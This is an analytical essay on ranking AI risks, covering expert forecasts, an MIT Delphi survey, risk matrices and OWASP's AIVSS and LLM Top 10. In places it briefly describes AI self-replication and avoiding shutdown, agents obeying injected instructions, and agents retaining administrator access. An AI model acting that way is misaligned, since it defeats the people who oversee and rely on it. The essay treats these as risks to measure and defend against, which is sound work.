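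The two groups' forecasts changed little over eight weeks of argument. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of them cited the policy response to AI risk, at a time when the new model GPT-4 had caught the attention of governments and the public. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the deadlock. They also agreed that AI would probably surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics put the probability at 90% and the concerned at 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

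One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but that sceptic thought such a finding only 1% likely. A theoretical solution to the alignment problem that convinced experts would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 2% but would not change the sceptics' estimates. For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

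The organisers chose the 22 participants because they disagreed, so these medians don't represent expert opinion in general. They are better evidence of why people disagree, and they suggest that the events of the next few years won't resolve the disagreement.

### "Near-term" and "long-term"

The concerned participants placed most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics placed most of it later. Their dispute therefore fits badly under the label writers often give this kind of disagreement, near-term versus long-term concerns.

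In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four distinctions: how advanced the AI system is, how far into the future its effects reach, how well anyone understands the problem, and how extreme the harm could be. All four are matters of degree. Even a single author may switch between them. For example, a guide to AI policy that they quote defines near-term issues by date, as those society faces today, but long-term issues by capability, as those that mainly arise once AI is much more advanced.

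Some important risks therefore fit neither label. An ordinary credit-scoring system could entrench inequality for generations, which is a long-term effect of present technology. A very advanced system could do harm within months of its release. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect the lasting effects of today's systems because neither camp treats them as its concern.

The first two distinctions correspond to separate questions in a ranking: when the harmful event could happen, and how long afterwards to count the damage. The length of the damage period can matter a great deal even when the event is due this year, as the permanent loss of $1 trillion a year showed. A ranking should account for a harm's certainty in the evidence and its extremity in the objective function. Someone who asks a panel for "long-term risks" may get a list of extreme and speculative ones, and then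 conclude that risks grow with the horizon even though the wording of the request produced that result.

The labels also hide what people are arguing about. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it would come soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two sides really disagreed about how important and useful it is to work on the problem now.

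Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, add that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" both carry a judgement. "Near-term" can make people who work on discrimination sound short-sighted, although discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future. "Long-term" flatters people who worry about losing control of AI, although losing control may cause serious harm within a decade.

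### When the distant risks come closer

Some forecasters now expect the most advanced systems much sooner than that. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasters belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*.

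Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on a report by METR on the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that progress there is running at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions. If AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, the figure they use.

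Forecasting that a dangerous capability will arrive sooner affects short-horizon rankings most. A hypothetical capability with a 0.3% chance of causing a $50 trillion catastrophe in the year it arrives, and no danger in other years, has an expected loss of $150 billion. Over ten years, it ranks above the security incidents, whose expected loss is $100 billion, whichever year it arrives. Over two years, the security incidents' expected loss is $20 billion, so the capability still ranks above them if it arrives in year two. If it arrives in year eight, its expected loss over those two years is zero. An analyst unsure of the date would rank it first over two years once the chance of such an early arrival passed about 13%. If many people came to accept forecasts of early arrival, a gap as wide as the one between AI's short-term rank of 30th and long-term rank of 5th in the World Economic Forum's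 survey should narrow.

The forecasts have moved a lot in one year. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Even their most aggressive model then gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7x AI-driven speed-up by November.

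The forecast could move back, since it moved this far because of one report about one company. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion. Their methods put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods rely on METR's report or on Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement adds less support than agreement between independent estimates would.

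In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect capabilities to improve quickly, but they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast AI affects society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. This is a good reason to expect delay in harms that depend on adoption, such as mass unemployment, but a weaker one for harms that need nobody's cooperation, such as a criminal using AI to break into a network or a system acting against its own developer. The same forecast of capabilities can therefore imply a long delay for one harm and almost none for another.

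### Forecasting far ahead and acting in time

A longer horizon covers more of the possible harm but depends on worse forecasts. As Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge, most evidence about the accuracy of human forecasters comes from geopolitical questions whose answers are known within two years. They cite work by Philip Tetlock and others (2023) in which experts were much less accurate when forecasting 25 years ahead than two, but still beat a simple extrapolation of past rates on some kinds of question. Nobody has a comparable test of forecasts for 2100 or 3023.

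Even short-range forecasts about AI can be far off. In 2022, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025. Past accuracy also doesn't show which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts from 2022 with the outcomes of 38 questions on AI, weapons, energy and other subjects, and found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate overall.

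An analyst can give a distant risk a range of probabilities instead of a single figure, then check whether the ranking holds across the whole range. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk. Suppose a die has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, and no single number in that range describes what the player knows.

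Poor forecasts are a reason to wait only if waiting does little harm, which may not be true for protections that take a long time to build. Suppose a protection costs $20 billion, takes five years to build and then halves the yearly probability of Risk B. Over ten years, it prevents $12.5 billion of expected loss if the probability stays constant, which is less than it costs. If the probability doubles every year, it prevents about $2.5 trillion.

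An official who doesn't know whether the risk is constant or doubling could start now, or wait two years and start only if the risk turns out to be growing. Waiting saves $7.5 billion if the risk is constant and loses about $240 billion if it is doubling, so waiting is better only if the chance of doubling is below about 3%. Even 3% overstates the case for waiting, because it assumes the official will know after two years whether the risk is growing. Two years without a catastrophe would be little evidence either way, since that is almost as likely when the yearly probability is 2 in 10,000 as when it is 1 in 10,000.

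This reasoning can also justify too many protections. People can describe hundreds of scenarios with a 3% chance of explosive growth, and no government can pay for a separate protection against each. Better forecasts would help most in choosing which scenarios to protect against. Until those exist, there is a good case for favouring protections that would be useful in many scenarios, and for starting first on those that take longest to put in place.

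The horizon also has to be at least as long as the time needed to build a protection. A firm that can replace its login keys in a few months can safely use a one-year ranking. But a protection that takes five years to build prevents no harm in the first two, so an official who counted only the next two years would reject it every year and still lack it when a catastrophe came.

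## How the rating scale changes the order: 272 experts on 24 risks

The order of the risks can depend on the rating scale, even when everyone counts harm over the same period. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues, most of them at MIT and the University of Queensland, asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks over the period from 2025 to 2030. They got several different orders from the same panel.

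### How the panel worked

The study used the Delphi method, a survey in several rounds in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The first round was in September 2025. In October and November, the experts saw charts of the previous ratings, anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments. The form already contained each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

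The researchers emailed people from a database of authors, conference attendees and referrals, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. These two routes reached 826 people, of whom 163 completed the survey. The rest of the panel, about 40%, came through professional networks or a public self-nomination form. All participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to work on AI risk or governance. The experts came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry about AI more than other experts do.

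Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An average of 21.5 points on "catastrophic" therefore means that the experts gave catastrophic harm an average probability of 21.5%, not that 21.5% of them expect a catastrophe. The project's web page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Severity & Concern*, wrongly describes such figures as the percentage "who chose Catastrophic".

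The experts rated each risk under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no AI-specific protections. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

### The orders from one panel

The researchers calculated mean severity by numbering the levels from 1 to 5 and averaging them, weighted by the experts' points. The first five risks below have the highest mean severity. Misalignment (AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones) and environmental harm (such as pollution from powering data centres) rank lower.

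| Risk | Raters | Mean severity | Catastrophic probability, business as usual | Catastrophic probability, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 7% |
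| Misalignment | 125 | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | Outside the top five | 17% | 12% |

The 17% figure for environmental harm and the 7% figure for false information come from the trade news site PPC Land. The site misreports the panel's top concerns, so these figures may also be unreliable.

Dangerous capabilities (AI abilities that could enable mass harm) and competitive dynamics (races that lead developers to release unsafe systems) tie on mean severity, but dangerous capabilities is 4.9 percentage points higher on catastrophic probability. Their 95% confidence intervals, 16.9–26.4% and 12.0–21.6%, overlap so much that another panel might have given the two risks the same probability. The gap between dangerous capabilities and false information, whose interval is 8.9–18.1%, is better supported.

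Journalists have confused the ranking by mean severity with the ranking by probability of catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) lists the five risks with the highest mean severity, including false information, which has a 12.8% probability of catastrophe. Misalignment (about 17%) and governance failure (about 14%) have higher probabilities but aren't on the list.

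The researchers also asked the whole panel to pick the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, ahead of power centralisation with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and trusting them in a medical emergency, came 8th on this list but 20th by mean severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may be more noticeable to people outside the field, or that the severity scale may miss part of what worries experts.

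One expert's comment supports the second explanation. The expert chose overreliance because it develops silently and is hard to reverse, and deliberately left out likely harms that new safeguards would probably reduce. The severity scale doesn't measure reversibility separately, and the question about top concerns included no baseline, so the expert supplied both.

### Why the average misleads

Averaging levels 1 to 5 treats every step between levels as equal, but in money each step is at least a hundred times as large as the one before. *Severity × Likelihood*, the study by the research group MIT FutureTech, uses an invented risk to explain the average. The table gives each level a representative loss and applies these losses to that risk.

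| Level | Financial loss in the rubric | Representative loss | Probability | Part of the average | Part of the expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Under $10,000 | $1,000 | 20% | 0.20 | $200 |
| 2 Minor | $10,000 to $1 million | $100,000 | 30% | 0.60 | $30,000 |
| 3 Substantial | $1 million to $100 million | $10 million | 30% | 0.90 | $3 million |
| 4 Severe | $100 million to $10 billion | $1 billion | 15% | 0.60 | $150 million |
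| 5 Catastrophic | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | $1 trillion | 5% | 0.25 | $50 billion |
| Total | | | 100% | 2.55 | About $50.2 billion |

The catastrophic level accounts for a tenth of the average but 99.7% of the expected loss. A risk certain to do substantial harm, and no more, would have a higher average of 3 but an expected loss of only $10 million, about 5,000 times smaller.

By the same arithmetic, two risks can tie at 3.49 and still have very different expected losses. If 4.9 percentage points of a risk's probability move from catastrophic to severe, and another 4.9 move from minor to substantial, its average rating stays the same. But the first shift removes about $49 billion of expected loss, while the second adds about $485,000.

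With these representative losses, ranking risks by expected loss is almost the same as ranking them by the probability of catastrophe. All the levels below catastrophic can together add at most $1 billion to a risk's expected loss, the same as a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. So if the catastrophic probabilities of two risks differ by more than 0.1 percentage points, the risk with the higher probability has the higher expected loss. Under business as usual, the expected loss is about $215 billion for dangerous capabilities, $210 billion for weapons and cyberattacks, $180 billion for power centralisation, $166 billion for competitive dynamics and $128 billion for false information.

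The order is not very sensitive to the choice of $1 billion and $1 trillion. Even with the smallest possible gap, $10 billion for severe and $100 billion for catastrophic, competitive dynamics would overtake dangerous capabilities only if its probability of severe harm were about 49 percentage points higher. Giving different risks different representative losses could easily change the order. If a catastrophe from false information typically cost $10 trillion and the others $1 trillion, the expected loss from false information would be about $1.3 trillion, the highest of the five. We can't tell from the experts' points whether this is so, because both losses belong to level 5.

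The average level is useful for describing the typical scale of harm. Since the levels rise by large multiples, it works roughly like an average of the number of digits in the loss, so it gives little weight to the rare outcomes that dominate expected loss.

Even as a measure of typical harm, the average can distinguish only slightly between these risks. Several experts gave little or no probability to the two lowest levels because AI had already caused deaths or large losses. One pointed out that if 200 graphic designers earning $50,000 each lost a year's work, the damage would exceed $1 million, the threshold for substantial harm. That loss comes to $10 million, and the question covered the whole world over five years. If most experts reasoned this way, they were in effect using only three of the five levels, which may partly explain why the top five averages are within 0.05 of each other.

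### Whether the levels are equivalent

The rubric, adapted from earlier scales by CSET and the researcher Simon Mylius, describes each level for ten kinds of harm. A catastrophe can mean more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", among other things. MIT FutureTech told the experts to use the highest level that applied when several kinds of harm were possible, so a risk had to cross only one of these thresholds to be rated catastrophic.

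The levels equate deaths with money at uneven rates. Substantial harm means 1 to 99 casualties or $1 million to $100 million, which is roughly $1 million per casualty. The severe level ends at 1 million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death. The catastrophic level starts at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. A ranking that mixes deadly and costly risks depends on these rates, even though nobody intended them as prices for a life.

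Other kinds of harm also fit the rubric poorly. A privacy breach affecting more than a million people counts as severe, the same level as hundreds of thousands of deaths. Election interference counts as minor, the same level as non-fatal injuries. Harm to AI systems, one of the 24 risks, isn't in the rubric, and the researchers ask readers not to treat its low ratings as evidence that it is unimportant.

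Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these problems and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. A catastrophe involving lock-in would then count a hundred times as much as others at the same level. With that weighting, power centralisation would move ahead of dangerous capabilities if just 0.2% of its catastrophic probability concerned lock-in and none of the probability for dangerous capabilities did.

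In a pilot with six experts, the threshold for catastrophic financial losses was $10 billion, but some AI-related risks already cost more than that every year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion, which left no level for a loss of $50 billion. The new threshold is also low for a civilisational disaster, at less than 0.1% of the world's annual output.

Some experts divided the $100 billion by five and treated $20 billion a year as catastrophic. One of them wrote that AI-assisted cyberattacks already far exceed that amount. On this reading, the catastrophe is almost certain, whereas someone who pictured a single $100 billion attack might think it unlikely. If 15% of the experts had used the yearly threshold and answered 100%, and the rest had answered 7%, the average would be 21%, the same as the published figure for weapons and cyberattacks. So we can't tell from the average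 alone whether the experts disagreed about AI or about what the question meant.

The experts also had to decide whether to subtract benefits. One observed that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, they would lose $100 billion in total, which counts as catastrophic even if society as a whole were flourishing. Another asked whether to count all the harm AI does or only the harm that wouldn't happen without it. For example, a formula for estimating kidney function may cause deaths by delaying transplants, but the alternative may be an expensive test that the same patients can't get.

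Slattery (2026), one of the lead researchers, announced the study in *Prioritizing Risks from AI*. In a comment, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every cause instead of AI alone. If they hardly changed, AI might have just become part of activities that were already dangerous. The study doesn't make this comparison, so it can't separate the harm AI adds from harm that involves AI but would have happened without it.

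These ambiguities also affect comparisons with other forecasts. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that estimated a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, but those tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths. If probability fell in proportion to the death toll, a 21.5% chance of 1 million deaths would imply about a 0.03% chance of 800 million, which is within that range. Nobody knows whether probability falls that way, and much of the 21.5% may reflect financial or institutional harm rather than deaths. The gap between the figures is therefore poor evidence that the two groups disagree.

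Adding up the 24 probabilities would not give the overall chance of catastrophe, which depends on how the risks are related. Eighteen of the risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. At exactly 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if all 18 described the same event. The categories overlap, since an AI-designed bioweapon fits both dangerous capabilities and weapons. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the probabilities into one figure.

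### What the baseline changes

Under business as usual, the experts gave competitive dynamics and environmental harm almost the same probability of catastrophe, about 17%. With pragmatic mitigations, the estimate falls to 7% for competitive dynamics but only to 12% for environmental harm, the same as for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. The estimate for inequality and unemployment also stays above 10%, at 11%.

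Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons why some risks fall further than others. Experts may think them easier to reduce, protections may already be on the way, or a high rating may have more room to fall. The last reason can't explain the gap between competitive dynamics and environmental harm, because their ratings start at about the same level. But different groups of experts, of 68 and 34 people, rated the two risks, so the gap may partly reflect who answered.

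The experts also had different mitigations in mind. The researchers described the mitigations only briefly, and they acknowledge that this added noise. One expert on competitive dynamics imagined developers setting up a joint insurance company and policing each other through it. Another, writing about power centralisation, assumed that mitigations would target safety and not address competition. A third, on misalignment, expected much of the benefit to come from slowing AI progress, which many people would not consider pragmatic.

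Which column to use depends on the decision. Someone preparing for the harm that sensible precautions won't prevent should look at the ratings with mitigations, where environmental harm is near the top. The reduction is more useful for choosing where to add precautions, and it is about 10 percentage points for competitive dynamics and 5 for environmental harm. The researchers didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so the reduction is only a starting point.

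### Risk matrices

Many organisations rank risks with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each risk goes into a cell whose colour, usually green, yellow or red, shows its priority. MIT FutureTech's chart of the Delphi results similarly plots mean severity against the probability of at least substantial harm, and marks the upper right as needing immediate attention.

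A risk with a 25% chance of catastrophe and otherwise negligible harm would score 2.0 and 25% on this chart, far from the upper right. A risk certain to cause substantial harm would score 3.0 and 100%. Using the representative losses, the first risk has an expected loss of $250 billion and the second has an expected loss of $10 million.

Louis Anthony Cox (2008) proved in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that ordinary matrices can make the same kind of mistake. Take a simple matrix that divides likelihood at 50% and losses at $50 million, with a maximum loss of $100 million. A risk that is low on both sides is green, one that is high on one side is yellow, and one that is high on both is red:

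| Invented risk | Probability | Loss | Colour | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty advice | 35% | $40 million | Green | $14 million |
| Stolen model | 15% | $60 million | Yellow | $9 million |
| Payment fraud | 60% | $15 million | Yellow | $9 million |

The green risk has the highest expected loss. In each row, the probability and the loss as a share of $100 million add up to 75%. For risks that follow this pattern, every green risk has a higher expected loss than every yellow one, so ranking them by coin toss would be more accurate than ranking them by colour. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. This pattern matters for AI because common harms such as fraud tend to be small and the largest harms tend to be rare.

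Cox also considered a modest standard for matrices, that every red risk should have a higher expected loss than every green one. A matrix that meets this standard cannot have a red cell in the lowest row of likelihood, because that row includes probabilities so close to zero that the expected loss is smaller than that of some green risk. A catastrophe with a 1 in 10,000 chance will normally fall in that row, so a matrix that meets the standard cannot then give it top priority.

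Defenders of matrices usually say they are only for rough sorting, which is fair when a company has hundreds of possible problems and little data or time to decide which ones deserve a proper analysis. It can safely use a matrix to set aside risks that are both unlikely and small compared with the rest. But the matrix becomes misleading when someone uses its colours to divide a budget or to compare a common small harm with a rare huge one.

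Rough sorting is more reliable when every level of likelihood and loss covers a factor of ten. Adding a risk's two level numbers then gives its expected loss to within a factor of 100, so any two risks whose totals differ by at least two are in the right order. This works only if every level has an upper and a lower limit. The Delphi rubric's top level has no upper limit, so a $100 billion wave of cybercrime and the extinction of humanity both score 5.

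## How security engineers rank AI threats

Security engineers usually have more flaws to fix than time to fix them, so they must decide which to fix first. Each item on their lists is a flaw in a particular system or a class of attack against it. For example, an office assistant may obey instructions hidden in an incoming email. Engineers rank these threats for the system's owner, who decides how much risk is acceptable and pays for the repairs. The rankings cover a short period, either the weeks until the next round of patches or the year of a security budget.

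These choices suit security engineers' work, but they exclude some dangers. Loss of human control over AI won't appear in a repair queue, because nobody can patch it and no single owner would bear the harm.

### Four common measures

Engineers had several ways to rank flaws long before AI agents arrived, and each measures something different:

| Measure | What it measures | Period | Whose harm counts |
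|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Technical severity if an attack succeeds | None | The flawed system and others connected to it |
| EPSS | Probability that attackers will use the flaw | 30 days | Nobody's, since it measures no harm |
| SSVC | How soon an organisation should act | Until the next decision | The organisation's, and in some versions the public's |
| Annualised loss | Expected cost | One year | The owner's |

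The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. A scorer records how an attacker could reach the system, how hard the attack would be, and how much it would damage the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data or services. The base score does not measure how likely an attack is.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model, supplies that missing probability by estimating the chance that attackers somewhere will exploit a publicly catalogued flaw within 30 days. A constant 5% chance every 30 days would mean about a 46% chance over a year, but attackers' interest in a flaw rises and falls.

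Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. An engineer answers questions such as whether attackers already use the flaw and how much the organisation depends on the affected system. The answers lead to an action, such as fixing the flaw immediately or waiting for the next scheduled update. Two organisations can rightly reach different decisions about the same flaw.

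Annualised loss is the expected loss over one year, usually counted for the owner alone:

annualised loss = cost of one incident × expected incidents per year

Suppose one flaw would let an attacker take over an AI agent's server, and it has a CVSS score of 9.3 and an EPSS probability of 0.5%. A second flaw would expose some customer records, and it has a CVSS score of 6.9 and an EPSS probability of 40%. The takeover flaw ranks first by CVSS but second by EPSS. The owner could also rank the two by annualised loss. If a takeover is expected to cost $2 million and happen once in 50 years, its annualised loss is $40,000. If a records exposure is expected to cost $250,000 and happen once in five years, its annualised loss is $50,000, so it ranks first. The order would reverse if a takeover cost more than $2.5 million.

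AI makes the last three measures harder to use. EPSS covers only flaws listed in the public catalogue, and many weaknesses in a company's own AI assistant are never listed there. Annualised loss and SSVC both require some information about what attackers are doing, and there is little of it for new kinds of attack.

### Scoring an agent as well as a flaw

CVSS can still score a flaw in an AI agent, but the same flaw may do more damage in an agent than in ordinary software. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to account for this. Version 0.8 starts with the CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do.

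The assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors:

- acting without human approval
- access to powerful tools
- control through ordinary language
- use of information about its surroundings
- unpredictable behaviour
- reasoning that nobody can trace
- memory that lasts between sessions
- the ability to take on different identities
- work with other agents
- the ability to change itself

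The sum of these factors decides how much of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 the agent closes:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already use the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent protection, 0.83 for partial protection, and 0.67 for strong protection.

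Take a flaw with a CVSS score of 7.5 in a simple tool with a factor sum of 1. The gap is 2.5, so the uplift is 2.5 × 0.1 × 0.97, or about 0.2, and the final score is 7.7. A flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0 in an agent with a factor sum of 9 gets an uplift of 5 × 0.9 × 0.97, or about 4.4, and ends at 9.4. The order reverses, but other assumptions can reverse it again:

| Assumption | Flaw in simple tool | Flaw in agent | First |
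|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS alone | 7.5 | 5.0 | Simple tool |
| AIVSS, demonstrated attacks, no mitigation | 7.7 | 9.4 | Agent |
| AIVSS, theoretical attacks, no mitigation | 7.6 | 7.3 | Simple tool |
| AIVSS, demonstrated attacks, strong mitigation for the agent only | 7.7 | 6.3 | Simple tool |

The last row shows how much the score depends on the baseline. With strong mitigation, even a flaw that would otherwise score 10 is rated "Medium", at 6.7. OWASP calls the 0.67 multiplier a provisional value that its designers agreed on, and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their protections work.

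Engineers can use a high uplift to decide what to change. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually steers an assistant into giving inaccurate results. The flaw scores 2.1 on CVSS but 7.1 on AIVSS, because the agent has a factor sum of 6.5. Even if a patch cut the CVSS score almost to zero, the AIVSS score would still be about 6.3. OWASP therefore recommends limiting the agent's freedom, tools or memory in such cases.

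### The ceiling at 10

OWASP scored ten example scenarios, of which these are six:

| Scenario | CVSS | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker controls the agent that directs a company's other agents | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| Injected instructions make an agent infect internal systems | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| An agent keeps an administrator's access from an earlier session | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| A corrupted open-source library takes over the agent's computer | 9.3 | 9.7 |
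| False data makes an agent shut off a city's water | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| An attacker steers an assistant into giving inaccurate results | 2.1 | 7.1 |

Across all ten scenarios, CVSS scores span 7.3 points and AIVSS scores span 2.9. Three scenarios are rated "Critical" (9.0 or higher) under CVSS, compared with seven under AIVSS.

Like the averages in the Delphi study, these scores rank items without measuring how far apart they are. OWASP warns users not to average them. An agent with one flaw at 9.8 and nine at 2.0 has an average of about 2.8. Fixing the nine minor flaws would raise its average to 9.8, even though the agent would be safer. The formula has the same problem, since it adds up ten factors as if a step on one were worth as much as a step on any other.

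OWASP also tells users to treat scores within the same severity band as equal, so the water shutdown ties with six other scenarios. Its decimal score is lower partly because the CVSS assessment includes the disruption of the treatment system but no harm beyond it, such as a hospital losing water.

Counting that harm could raise the score by at most 0.8, because the scale stops at 10. The top scenario, in which a company suffers leaked data and unwanted deletions, already scores 10.0, so an attack that killed a million people could not score higher. If the company lost $10 million and the attack caused $50 trillion in losses, the attack's losses would be five million times as large, but both would have the same score.

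This is tolerable for a repair queue, since an engineer should fix both flaws at once, but it makes AIVSS unsuitable for comparing a company's security flaws with catastrophic risks.

Even within OWASP's document, the rankings differ. Part 1 lists threats in what it describes as descending order of severity, as judged by experts, with tool misuse first and goal manipulation last. A December 2025 survey of contributors put access control failures first, closely followed by attacks on critical systems and goal manipulation. The scored examples put control of the directing agent first and goal manipulation last, partly because they score single scenarios rather than whole categories and the goal-manipulation scenario is mild. The survey averages were also close together, within 31% of the available range.

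### Votes and incidents in the OWASP Top 10

A better-known OWASP list ranks classes of risk for all applications built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition, *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, in August:

| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input makes the model act against its developer's intentions |
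| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The system reveals confidential data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Outside software, data or models are unsafe |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts what the model learns from |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use overloads the system or runs up costs |
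| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A wrong answer looks credible enough to act on |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Users extract hidden instructions or settings |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The system's store of searchable text is insecure |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output unchecked |

Earlier editions of the OWASP list relied on practitioners' judgement. This time OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told the security company ReversingLabs that 6,639 of them had enough detail for automated classifiers to sort. The practitioners' vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The project leaders gave the vote more weight so that one unusual year of data couldn't override it.

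Misinformation had the largest difference in rank between the vote and the incidents, near the bottom in the first and near the top in the second, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Prompt injection ranked first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Both the vote and the incidents supported ranking excessive agency higher.

The ranking therefore depends heavily on the weights. For example, if prompt injection ranked 1st in the vote and 12th in the incidents, and misinformation ranked 9th and 2nd, OWASP's weights would give prompt injection an average rank of 3.75 and misinformation 7.25. Misinformation would move ahead if incidents counted for more than 44%.

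OWASP's calculation probably used more than ranks. Invicti reports that sensitive information disclosure ranked the same in the vote and in the incident data. If it came second in both, its average rank would be 2.0, ahead of prompt injection's. Prompt injection could still come first if the method also counted the size of its lead in the vote.

### Does defence hide the risk?

OWASP argues that prompt injection causes few recorded incidents because companies work hard to prevent it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes its conclusion that the public count "understates the risk". This is possible, but a low count can have other causes:

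recorded incidents = attempts × share that succeed × share that reach the database

Three very different situations can produce the same 50 records:

| Situation | Attempts | Successful attacks | Share recorded | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defence | 100,000 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Poor reporting | 100,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Few attackers | 5,000 | 100 | 50% | 50 |

The low count of successful attacks could reflect strong defences, poor reporting or few attackers, and the count alone can't distinguish between them. If defences are strong, the money already spent on them has been effective. If reporting is poor, there are ten times as many successful attacks as the count shows, and the defences work much less well than it suggests. If there are few attackers, the risk may be smaller than practitioners think.

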